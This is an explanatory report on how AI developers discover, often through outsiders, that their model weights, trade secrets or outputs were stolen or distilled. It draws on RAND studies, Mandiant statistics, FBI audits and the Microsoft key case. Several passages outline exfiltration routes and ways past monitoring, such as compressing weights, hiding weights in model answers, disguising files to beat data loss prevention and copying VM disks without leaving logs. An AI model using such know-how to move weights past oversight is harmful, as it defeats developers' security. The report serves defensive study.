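# How AI Developers Learn From Outsiders That Their Models or Secrets Have Been Stolen

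## What can be stolen, and why the owner may not notice

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend heavily on building AI models and keep much of what they build secret. A thief who copies a model, or the engineering knowledge behind it, leaves the original in place, so the company can go months without knowing that anyone else has it. Sometimes the company's own security staff discover the theft, but sometimes the company learns of it from outsiders, when a government agency calls, a criminal demands money, or a stranger posts the file on a public website.

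### Weights, secrets and imitation

The most valuable single thing to steal is the file of weights. A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone who has them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the US research organisation RAND, puts the size of a leading model's weights in the terabytes. For example, a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. That much data is conspicuous when sent over a network, but it fits on an ordinary portable drive.

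Nevo and colleagues cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. Those models are old now, but the gap between the two costs explains why stealing a model is attractive. A thief can also avoid the developer's safeguards. Developers monitor what customers ask of a model and train it to refuse dangerous requests. In the 2024 interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo points out that neither safeguard constrains someone running a private copy, who can remove the refusals with further training.

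Developers also hold trade secrets, meaning valuable information that the owner takes reasonable measures to keep confidential, such as training code, chip designs and notes on which experiments failed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, but a thief with enough computers and engineers can use a stolen training method to improve every model they build afterwards. Some of the best ideas in the field fit into a few sentences, and they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories.

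Stolen datasets vary more in value, because developers scrape or buy much of their training data and others can get the same data. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are valuable mainly for the systems and data they give access to. They are also the only items here that a developer can cancel after they are stolen.

Distillation, which requires no break-in, means training one model on another's outputs so that the new model acquires some of the older one's abilities, though their weights still differ. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In a joint advisory of September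 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, extended the accusation to six companies and described queries routed through resellers and proxies to hide who was sending them.

Outsiders often fail to distinguish these events. When the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo on distillation campaigns in April 2026, Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said that foreigners were breaking into American networks to extract the models. The headline of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the same campaigns as theft of secrets. Defense One's headline on the agencies' September advisory, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), did the same. Specialists also group these events together. Nevo and colleagues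 count distillation as a way of stealing weights because their definition of the loss includes mimicry.

Distillation queries pass through the developer's own service, or a partner's, and leave searchable records, but someone can copy the weight file without ever querying the model. So a developer who hears that "China has stolen your model" must work out what the speaker means before deciding whether to investigate the storage systems, the documents and staff, or the customer accounts.

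### Why a copy leaves no gap

When someone steals a model's weights by copying them, the original file remains in place and unchanged, and the model keeps answering customers as before. Copying only requires reading the file, which servers already do because they must load the weights before the model can answer anyone.

Some security checks compare a system with a trusted reference version. These detect tampering but not copying, because copying a file doesn't change it. At best, the theft leaves a record that an account read the file or that a machine sent out an unusual amount of data, which is useful only if someone has kept it and looks at it.

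### The ways in

Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways an attacker could get access to model weights, and sort them into nine groups. They drew on published cases and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Group | Routes | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using software flaws to run the attacker's own programs |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Obtaining passwords or keys and widening the access they give |
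| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Attacking the mechanism that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finding a misconfigured entrance or a less protected copy |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; imitation through a model's outputs |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping; reaching machines kept off the internet |
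| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Entering premises or tampering with devices, up to military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through vendors, equipment or borrowed code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planting an employee |

The experts also estimated how likely a single attacker would be to succeed by each route against an average technology company with ordinary defences. For criminal syndicates and insiders, they put bribery and extortion at 60 to 80 percent each. These figures are rounded opinions, and "success" means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed considerably about spying and physical intrusion, which are also the routes least likely to leave a trace in a computer log.

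For trade secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes in the same nine groups. Six of the routes are new, and they exist mainly because people can tell, show or overhear a secret. A friendly stranger at a party may draw an engineer into a conversation that no network log records, a former employee may remember the secret, or someone may read a screen over an employee's shoulder. Their experts ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat.

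### What a developer watches, and what slips past

Internal monitoring consists of the developer's own logs and alerts and the staff who read them. Access logs record which account opened which file and when. RAND's recommendations for weights add a register of every copy on the company's network, automated detection of unusual behaviour and regular searches for intruders already inside. For documents and code, companies use data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential files leaving by email, upload or removable drive. Alerts on large transfers suit weights especially well, because terabytes leaving a machine that normally sends out short text answers should stand out. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compression lets a thief move far less data, which makes these alerts less reliable and strict limits on outgoing traffic more important.

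Much of this monitoring fails against someone with legitimate access. An engineer who opens a design document for a competitor produces the same log entry as when opening it for work, and an outsider who logs in with that engineer's password may produce it too. Monitoring can still detect a change of habit, such as a person suddenly opening hundreds of another team's files, but a patient insider need not change habits much. The RAND study's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The second of the study's five security levels, which consists largely of good industry practice, is not designed to stop them.

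A thief can also disguise files to get them past data loss prevention software. The software identifies a confidential file by its label, location or contents, and changing the format or moving the text into an innocent-looking document may remove the features it checks for. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, got chip and software secrets past the company's controls in roughly this way.

Weights can also be smuggled out hidden in other data, and recent research concentrates on that danger. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the answers that model-serving machines send to users, in case a compromised machine has hidden pieces of the weights in them. The check runs the same prompt on a trusted machine and compares the answers. Uncompromised machines also disagree occasionally, because of tiny numerical differences between runs. *Anytime-valid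 detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore adds up weak evidence over many answers instead of raising an alarm at a single mismatch. It uses a running score called an e-process, which starts at 1 and has an expected value of at most 1 as long as nothing is wrong. If the alarm is set to sound at a score of 100, a standard theorem guarantees that the chance of it ever sounding without cause is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitoring runs.

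That guarantee matters because staff stop investigating an alarm that is usually wrong. It assumes that honest live traffic behaves like the trusted traffic the researchers used to calibrate the score. They tested the method on four models, including against an attacker who alters only the choices where an honest machine could plausibly have gone either way. But the method can only detect theft through the model's answers, so it would miss someone who copies the file from storage or carries it out of the building.

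Some copies are on other people's machines. Developers rent computers from cloud providers, and some let customers run a model on their own premises. The developer then sees only the logs its partner chooses to share, and if an intruder enters through the partner's systems, the evidence is in the partner's records. The RAND experts gave leading state agencies a better than 80 percent chance of exploiting an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data at an average company.

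Intruders can also enter a company's network through a supplier. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders probably working for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The intruders then targeted more than 200 of them, including careful companies such as Microsoft and the security firm FireEye. Nevo estimates in the interview that the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access.

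RAND's 2024 study states that most intrusions by the best-resourced attackers persist for years before discovery. The support for this is weaker than it looks, because the cited source measures how long unknown software flaws survive, not how long intrusions do. National security experts also told the researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, which is anecdotal but better-grounded evidence.

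### Signals from outside

An outside signal is evidence of a theft that the developer gets from a source other than its own monitoring. It may be a deliberate message, such as a warning from the FBI or a call from a supplier, or something the thief does with the stolen material, such as publishing it or building a product with it. These signals vary widely in quality, and four questions help to compare them.

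Delay here means the time from the first theft to the day the developer learns of it. If a warning comes while an intruder is still copying files, the developer can cut the connection. A year later, it can change passwords and improve its defences, but it cannot retrieve the stolen copy of the weights. The delay is often known only as a minimum, because nobody can establish when the first theft took place.

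Most outside signals of a theft depend on somebody drawing attention to it. An extortionist has to make contact to get paid, but an intelligence service that runs stolen weights in its own data centre has no reason to contact anyone. Only another government, a defector or a mistake is likely to expose it. The cases on public record therefore overrepresent thieves who wanted attention or were clumsy.

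A signal can be a false positive, meaning that it points to a theft that did not happen. Criminals bluff about what they hold, and a rival's model may resemble the developer's because of distillation or because both companies trained on similar data. A false positive takes weeks to investigate and can lead the developer to make a public accusation it cannot prove.

How much the developer learns about what was taken depends on the signal. An engineer can identify a stolen weight file on a public website by comparing it with the original. A warning that names only the victim tells the developer almost nothing about what was taken, and an investigation may not fill in the rest. In the SolarWinds case, investigators established which networks the intruders had entered and that they had taken large amounts of information, but according to Nevo, the full contents are still not publicly known.

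## How often victims learn from outsiders, and how late

Too few thefts from AI developers are publicly known to calculate a reliable rate for any of these signals. The nearest substitute is data on break-ins at organisations of all kinds. Mandiant, a Google-owned incident response firm, investigates break-ins and removes intruders for clients, and has published statistics on its cases since 2010. The latest are in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigative work in 2025.

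### Who raises the alarm

In 2025, nearly half of victims first learned of the intrusion from outside. Police forces, cybersecurity companies, business partners and other third parties told 34%, and another 14% heard from the attacker, typically in a ransom note. The remaining 52% found the intrusion themselves, for example through a security alert or an employee who noticed something odd.

How victims find out depends on what the attacker wants. In ransomware cases, where criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, the attacker told the victim 44% of the time, compared with 10% in all other cases. The table gives Mandiant's 2025 figures. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is in a network before being detected.

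| | Victim found it | Outside party told victim | Attacker told victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Share of ransomware cases | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| Share of other cases | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Median dwell time, all cases | 9 days | 26 days | 7 days |
| Median dwell time, ransomware | 12 days | 8 days | 5 days |

Mandiant also gives a median of 25 days for "external notification", but that figure combines notifications from outside parties with those from attackers. For outside parties alone the median was 26 days, the same as the 2024 figure in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025). The combined median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 25, even though the median for outside parties did not change and the median for attackers rose only from five days to seven. A median taken over two such different groups can jump when a few cases near the middle shift, so the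 rise is poor evidence that outsiders have become slower.

Among ransomware victims, the median time to discovery was longer for those who found the attack themselves than for those who heard from an outside party, so internal detection is not always faster. But ransomware made up only 13% of the investigations, so these medians are based on far fewer cases.

Even the fastest of these routes may be too slow to prevent a theft. Google Cloud, which includes Mandiant, reported with the 2023 figures that Mandiant's red teams, which test clients' networks by attacking them with permission, need five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives. An intruder of similar skill would usually have finished about three weeks before an outside party notified the victim.

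The delay that matters to an AI developer starts at the first theft, so dwell time measures it only roughly. An intruder may explore a network for weeks before copying anything, and many never copy anything that investigators can identify. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations, and in 59% of those involving cloud services. A thief can also take everything in the first few hours and then wait. In a campaign against Oracle's E-Business Suite, a widely used business software package, attackers were breaking in successfully by August 2025, but the extortion emails arrived in September.

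### Fifteen years of figures

The series starts with cases from 2011. In an early edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends*, 94% of victims had learned of the breach from outsiders, and the median intruder had been in the network for 416 days before being discovered. The table below combines figures from the two latest editions, and its "outsiders" include attackers.

| Year | Victims told by outsiders | Median dwell time, all cases (days) | Told by outsiders (days) | Found internally (days) |
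|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 94% | 416 | – | – |
| 2012 | 63% | 243 | – | – |
| 2013 | 67% | 229 | – | – |
| 2014 | 69% | 205 | – | – |
| 2015 | 53% | 146 | 320 | 56 |
| 2016 | 47% | 99 | 107 | 80 |
| 2017 | 38% | 101 | 186 | 57.5 |
| 2018 | 41% | 78 | 184 | 50.5 |
| 2019 | 53% | 56 | 141 | 30 |
| 2020 | 41% | 24 | 73 | 12 |
| 2021 | 47% | 21 | 28 | 18 |
| 2022 | 63% | 16 | 19 | 13 |
| 2023 | 54% | 10 | 13 | 9 |
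| 2024 | 57% | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 2025 | 48% | 14 | 25 | 9 |

Dwell times fell enormously, but the share of victims who learned of the intrusion from outsiders did not show a similar decline. That share reached a low of 38% in 2017, rose to 63% in 2022 and has fluctuated since. In 2025, 52% of victims found the intrusion themselves, but that figure could easily be 40% in a later edition. A range of roughly 40% to 70% describes the share who learned from outsiders since 2012 better than any single figure.

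Better detection explains only part of the fall in dwell times. SecurityWeek pointed out that successful ransomware attacks can also lower the median, because victims learn of the intruder when their files stop opening. If that happens after five days, it counts as a quick discovery even though the company has lost all its files. Of these two causes, only better detection would help a developer whose thief stays quiet.

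Quiet intruders still take a long time to find. In 2025, the median time to detection was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Several of these workers went undetected for more than a year. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median, from 11 days to 14, largely to these two kinds of cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it encountered in 2025, up from 8% the year before.

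Some intrusions also last far longer than the overall median. Victims learned of 41.5% of intrusions within a week and another 20.1% within a month, but 11.6% lasted more than six months and 6% more than a year. None of the ransomware cases lasted more than a year. An intrusion by an intelligence service seeking a model's weights belongs among the long ones, so the 122-day figure is a better starting point for planning than the 14-day one.

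IBM's annual study of data breaches gives a much larger figure. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports the latest results, which cover 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. They took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. This figure includes the time between discovery and containment. It is also a mean, which a few very long cases can pull far above the median. In Mandiant's data, the mean would be about 45 days, three times the median, even if every intrusion had lasted only the shortest time in its bracket.

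In the IBM study, attackers took intellectual property in 32% of the breaches. In nearly 10%, they copied data onto removable media such as USB sticks, and these breaches took the longest to contain, at 258 days. However, the study covers breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records, and counting records suits customer databases better than a single stolen file. The published summary also doesn't break down the results by who discovered the breach.

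### The cases nobody counts

All these figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered, so the 52% is a share of known cases, not a victim's chance of catching an intruder.

Even a modest number of undiscovered intrusions would raise the median time to discovery considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that one intrusion in five is never discovered, since the true share is unknown. Half of all intrusions would then equal 62.5% of the discovered ones (0.5 divided by 0.8). Victims in Mandiant's 2025 data learned of 61.6% within 30 days, so the median for all intrusions would be slightly over a month instead of two weeks. If more than half were never discovered, there would be no median, because the typical victim would never find out.

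Attacks that take longer to discover also enter the data later. Each edition covers attacks that Mandiant identified in one calendar year, whenever they began. A spy who broke into a network in 2025 and stays hidden for three years will first appear in the figures for 2028.

The sample is biased in a different way, because it includes only organisations whose cases Mandiant investigated. A company that removes a minor infection the same afternoon has little reason to hire investigators, so the data probably make victims look slower than they are. Large companies with their own investigators may also be missing, and the effect of that is harder to guess. High-tech companies were the largest group in 2025, at 17% of investigations, but Mandiant's list of industries has no category for AI developers.

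In 2025, insiders accounted for only 6% of the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify, and most of those insiders were North Korean IT workers. When an engineer takes chip designs to a new employer, the case is more likely to go to lawyers and the police than to an incident response firm. The medians are therefore a poor guide to how long such a theft goes unnoticed.

The data also cannot show how often outside warnings are wrong, because the statistics cover only investigations that found a targeted attack. If a government agency warned a company about an intrusion that never happened, the resulting investigation would not be counted.

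### When the logs run out

After a warning, the developer has to establish what the intruder took, which is possible only if the relevant logs still exist. A standard period for keeping logs is 90 days. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) compares that period with the 393-day average length of intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives an intruder lasting, hidden control of a machine.

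If a developer discovers such an intrusion on day 393 and its logs go back to day 303, they cover 90 of the 393 days, or about 23%. The developer has lost the record of the first ten months, including how the intruder got in. If the intruder was equally likely to copy the weights on any day, there is a 77% chance that the log entry recording the copying is already gone. For an espionage case of 122 days, 90 days of logs cover 74% of the intrusion but miss the first month, including the break-in.

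Keeping logs longer helps only if the machines produced them. A China-linked espionage group placed the BRICKSTORM malware on network appliances, which cannot run the usual software for detecting intruders. Kutscher (2026), a Mandiant vice president, explains in his summary, *M-Trends 2026*, that such devices also have little storage, so investigators may find few traces on them. The group then moved to the servers that manage a company's virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. From there, attackers can copy a virtual machine's entire disk without logging into the machine, so its own logs will show nothing unusual.

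Some intruders also delete logs and disguise the changes they made to files. Mandiant therefore advises organisations to send logs immediately to a central store, where they survive even if an intruder controls the original machine. It also advises them to treat a machine's unexpected failure to send logs as an alarm, and to keep logs well beyond 90 days. Covering an average BRICKSTORM case from the start would require at least 13 months of logs.

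Missing logs also affect the statistics. In 2024, Mandiant could not determine how 34% of intrusions began, which it saw as a sign of poor logging and detection. Investigators date an intrusion from the earliest evidence they find, so if older evidence is gone, the recorded dwell time is a minimum.

A victim that cannot determine how much was stolen may have to assume and disclose the worst case. An AI developer that is warned late may know that someone broke in but be unable to rule out that they took the weights, so it may have to assume that someone else now has them.

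### A simple model of silence

A simple model gives a rough sense of how long a developer might wait for an outside signal if its own monitoring misses a theft. The model's rates are illustrative, not estimates from data.

Give each outside route a yearly rate. A route with rate λ stays silent for t years with probability exp(−λt). For example, a rate of 0.3 gives a 26% chance of at least one signal within a year. If the routes operate independently, the probabilities of silence multiply, which means that the rates add:

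chance of silence after t years = exp(−t × sum of the rates)

If leaks alert the developer at a rate of 0.3 per year, governments at 0.2 and all other routes together at 0.1, the total rate is 0.6 per year. The chance that the developer has heard nothing after one year is then exp(−0.6), or 55%. If the thief never publishes anything, there are no leaks, so the total rate falls to 0.3 and the chance of hearing nothing rises to 74%.

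| | Thief who may publish | Thief who never publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of yearly rates | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Silence after 1 year | 55% | 74% |
| Silence after 2 years | 30% | 55% |
| Silence after 5 years | 5% | 22% |
| Median wait for a signal | 14 months | 28 months |

At these rates, a year without any outside signal is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has just stolen its weights, a year without a signal should lower that estimate to about 6%, or to about 8% if the suspected thief would never publish the weights.

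In the model, known cases also overrepresent thieves who may publish. If half of all thieves may publish and half never do, the first group accounts for 64% of the thefts that become known within a year. Thieves who never publish account for 82% of the thefts still unknown after five years.

Its main weakness is that it assumes every route has a constant rate and works independently of the others. One leaked file can prompt calls from journalists, researchers and officials on the same day. If the rates were constant, the typical wait would be the same whichever route produced the first signal, but Mandiant's median was seven days when the attacker made contact and 26 days when an outside party did. An extortionist is probably most likely to write in the first weeks, while an agency may find the stolen files much later, during an unrelated investigation.

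Using one average rate for different thieves also understates how many thefts stay unknown for years. If the two kinds of thief in the table were equally common, 14% of thefts would still be unknown after five years, compared with 11% if every thief had the average rate of 0.45.

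## Warnings from governments

A government agency may learn of a theft before the victim does, because it watches the thieves. It may find a company's files on a server it has seized, hear about them from an informant or read about them in intercepted messages. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's 2019 *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process* examined how the FBI tells victims about such discoveries. FBI staff told the auditors that many victims did not know anyone had broken in until the bureau contacted them.

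### From the evidence to the phone call

At the time of the audit, CyWatch, an FBI unit that coordinates the handling of computer intrusions, received reports of victims from the FBI's own investigations, other agencies and the victims themselves. It rated the severity of each incident and passed it to the headquarters supervisor responsible for that threat, who decided whether to notify the victim. If so, CyWatch sent the task to the field office covering the victim's area, and an agent there visited, phoned or emailed the victim. That agent might therefore know little about the case, and several agents complained that their instructions had too little detail to be useful.

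The evidence can be very direct. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how, after Chinese hackers had been reading government email, US officials used a legal order to obtain a copy of the disk of a server the hackers had rented from an American company. The State Department discovered another compromised mailbox by analysing a seized server.

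A file of model weights, unlike a mailbox, may not have its owner's name on it. An agency that found one might have to ask developers to compare it with their own models, which would reveal that the agency had the file. Ordinary companies can be hard to identify too. The Inspector General's auditors found one victim under different names in two FBI systems because another company had bought it between the intrusion and the warning. Intelligence reports can also mask the names and internet addresses of American companies, and the need to protect victims' identities delayed some warnings.

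The intelligence that the FBI receives from other agencies is almost always classified as secret or higher, so agents have to get some of it declassified before they can share it. Agents and victims agreed that a useful warning contains the internet addresses of the affected machines, the dates of the intrusion, and enough detail about the intruder's activity to search for it in the logs.

A warning can also spoil an investigation, because a victim who shuts out the intruder ends the FBI's chance to watch. Justice Department guidelines allow investigators to withhold a notification that would interfere with a case. The FBI's cyber policy is a little stricter and requires agents to consider notifying the victim even then. EPIC, a privacy group, sued to obtain the FBI's procedures. Its *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019) reports a firmer rule, under which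 the FBI should notify the victim despite the interference. In practice, the FBI often warns the victim and asks for permission to monitor the intruder on the victim's systems. An AI developer might reasonably refuse if the intruder had not yet finished copying the weights.

Some warnings go to organisations that had nothing stolen. FBI investigators cannot always tell whether an attacker got into an organisation or only tried to, so their records call it a "targeted entity" in either case. The auditors did not estimate how many warnings went to organisations that had kept the attacker out.

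### What the 2019 audit found

The Office of the Inspector General looked mainly at warnings from November 2014 to December 2017. Its auditors interviewed 51 FBI officials and heard from 14 organisations that the FBI had warned. Most of the organisations thought highly of the FBI, but four were dissatisfied overall, and in one instance the FBI had contacted the wrong person. Seven said that at least one warning had come too late, or with too little detail, to be useful.

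A government agent warned one company about an intrusion nine months after it happened. The agent's information was thorough, but the company had trouble finding logs that old and had to hire an outside firm to deal with the intrusion.

Fourteen organisations are too few to estimate the dissatisfaction rate precisely. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 55%. The sample also couldn't include companies that the FBI had failed to warn, which were presumably less satisfied.

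The FBI's own records did not reliably show when it warned victims. Its tracking system, Cyber Guardian, contained 20,803 victim notifications by December 2017. At least 61 of them listed a warning date earlier than the date the reporting agency observed the incident. That is only 0.3%, but this check catches only dates in an impossible order. It would miss, for example, a warning that a clerk entered three weeks late.

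Many warnings never reached Cyber Guardian, which relied on agents using a special type of request for victim notifications. Of the 31 field agents interviewed, 29 did not use it, and five had never heard of it. Six contractors searched the FBI's case files by hand every day for missed notifications, but they could not read the files of the most sensitive cases, such as those where a source's life was at risk. When the auditors checked a sample of notifications from one national security case, two-thirds were missing from Cyber Guardian.

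Missing records can lead two agencies to warn the same company, which makes the government look disorganised and may alarm a victim that is quietly letting the FBI monitor an intruder. Because of the missing records, the auditors also could not calculate the average time between an agency noticing a threat and the victim hearing about it, so even the people running the warning process did not know how long it took.

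News coverage made one of the findings sound worse than it was. An Associated Press story carried by Infotel (2019) said that the FBI routinely failed to tell Americans about international espionage, because it almost never sent its usual letters in national security cases. Those letters inform victims of their legal rights. In the case the auditors examined, the FBI had told the 44 victims they identified about the intrusion, but none had received a letter. Two agents said that some colleagues deliberately avoided triggering the letters, and one of the two feared that a letter would upset a victim who had agreed to monitoring.

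The FBI accepted all 12 recommendations addressed to it. It promised guidance on how quickly agents should warn victims, a minimum set of details for every warning, and training in the record system. It also planned to replace Cyber Guardian in fiscal year 2019 with a system called CyNERGY, which would track how long each incident took to enter the system and how long the victim then waited for a warning. These would be the right figures to track, but the FBI's response contained only plans. The auditors expected CyNERGY to have some of the same problems as Cyber Guardian, because it would still depend on agents choosing the right type of request.

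### The calls to the Democratic National Committee

Even an accurate warning fails if the recipient doesn't believe it. In September 2015, FBI agent Adrian Hawkins phoned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, to report that a known group of hackers had compromised at least one of its computers. The person who answered transferred him to the help desk, according to *The Perfect Weapon* (Lipton, Sanger and Shane, 2016). Lipton explained in a radio interview that the technician thought the caller was an impostor (WBUR, *Inside The Russian Campaign To Hack The U.S. Election*, 2016).

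The Russian hackers had free access to the network for nearly seven months before the DNC's leaders learned of the attack and hired specialists, according to *The Perfect Weapon*, the Benton Institute's summary of the same article. In the meantime, the hackers moved on to other targets, including John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and later broke into his private email account.

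The technician's suspicion was reasonable, because hackers do pretend to be officials, and a stranger on the phone can't prove that he works for the FBI. But either side could have resolved the doubt within a day. The technician could have looked up the local FBI office's number and called back, or the FBI could have sent someone in person. Agents told the 2019 auditors that they prefer to visit in person when they don't know the victim.

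The case also makes delay harder to measure, because the warning reached the DNC's help desk in September 2015 but nobody with the authority to act on it heard until the following spring. For an AI developer, the useful date is the day the warning reaches someone who can take machines offline. Agents told the auditors that officials are much more likely to take a call from an agent they already know. A developer can therefore save time by giving the local FBI office a named contact in advance and telling the company's own help desk what to do when an agent calls.

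### The Microsoft signing key

The hackers whose server the US government examined in 2023 had used a key stolen from Microsoft to get into the mailboxes. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, which works like an entry pass, and signs it with a secret key. The email service accepts any token with a valid signature, so a thief with a copy of the key can make tokens that open other people's mailboxes.

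In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for corporate and government accounts too.

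The State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice the intrusion. On 15 June its security staff saw unusual access to its email, and the next day an alarm they had built, called Big Yellow Taxi, went off several times. The alarm had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that same day. The alarm relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought.

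Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had used stolen passwords or infected devices. It did not discover until 26 June that the passes were signed with its own key. Its investigators then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group could have obtained the key, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the group had probably found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory saved when software fails. It had not found any crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024. When the board completed its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key had been stolen, and it lacked the logs to find out.

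Microsoft took at least about six weeks to discover that the key had been stolen, counting from its first known misuse in mid-May 2023. The full delay is unknown. Microsoft believes that a break-in by the same group between April and August 2021 was probably connected, though it has no specific evidence for this. If the group took the key then, the theft went undiscovered for 22 to 26 months.

This theft was discovered because the thieves could only use the key by logging in to a service that other people monitored. If an intelligence service ran stolen weights privately, a customer like the State Department would see no sign of it.

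Once Microsoft knew, it had to warn the other victims. It sent text messages, emails and pop-up alerts, but some recipients doubted them, as the DNC's technician had, and dismissed them as possible spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. A month later, he learned from the FBI that someone had been in his account.

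The FBI then decided to notify every account owner it could identify. Microsoft gave it a list of the affected American accounts on 10 July, and by 25 July the FBI had identified nearly all the owners and begun assigning agents to contact the most sensitive ones. This was faster than in the cases that victims complained about in the 2019 audit. But the FBI started with a list of accounts and subscriber details, which spared it much of the work of identifying the victims.

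### Warnings about distillation

In April and September 2026, the US government publicly warned about foreign companies distilling American AI models. The April warning was a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, known as NSTM-4. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* dates it to 23 April, one day after a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to list and punish those responsible for distillation campaigns.

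Kratsios addressed the memo to the heads of federal agencies, but part of it concerned developers. Axios reported that the administration planned to share intelligence with American AI companies, including the campaigns' tactics, and to help them develop defences. The memo did not name any of the companies involved (Defense One, 2026), although Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly named some in February. Developers could learn little from the memo alone, so its value to them depended on what the government later shared in private.

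The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on 8 September (AA26-251A) was much more specific. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it in detail. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The table summarises the allegations against each company.

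| Company | Models it queried | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Training data for R1 and V3, including reasoning and legal work |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Training data for Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2; coding and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5 | Customer service and multi-step tasks for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, other Claude models, Gemini models | Training data for M2 |
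| StepFun | Claude models and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding and multi-step tasks for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Some of the models that DeepSeek allegedly queried, such as GPT-5, came out months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. These models could have contributed to later updates of R1 and V3, but not to the original versions, which had caused alarm in Washington.

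The agencies also said that the companies hid by spreading queries across pools of accounts and by buying access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that offer American models at a fraction of the official price and make customers hard to trace. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the companies also switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. MiniMax redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests that it had the accounts and software ready beforehand.

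Developers already knew much of this from their own records. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* traces the first observation to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed distillation attempts in February 2026. The advisory came more than six months after those disclosures and about 21 months after the earliest campaign it described. It also relied partly on the industry's own findings, which the agencies cited, about networks of fraudulent accounts. Officials may have told developers more, and sooner, in private.

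A government can help detect campaigns that are spread across several companies. For example, if a campaign splits a million queries evenly among four developers, with 5,000 accounts at each, every account sends only 50 queries. Each developer sees a quarter of the traffic, and no single account looks unusual. An agency that can combine records from developers, cloud providers and resellers has a better chance of recognising that the queries belong to one campaign. The agencies urged these companies to share information with each other, but according to SecureWorld they did not specify who should organise this or what legal protection participants would have.

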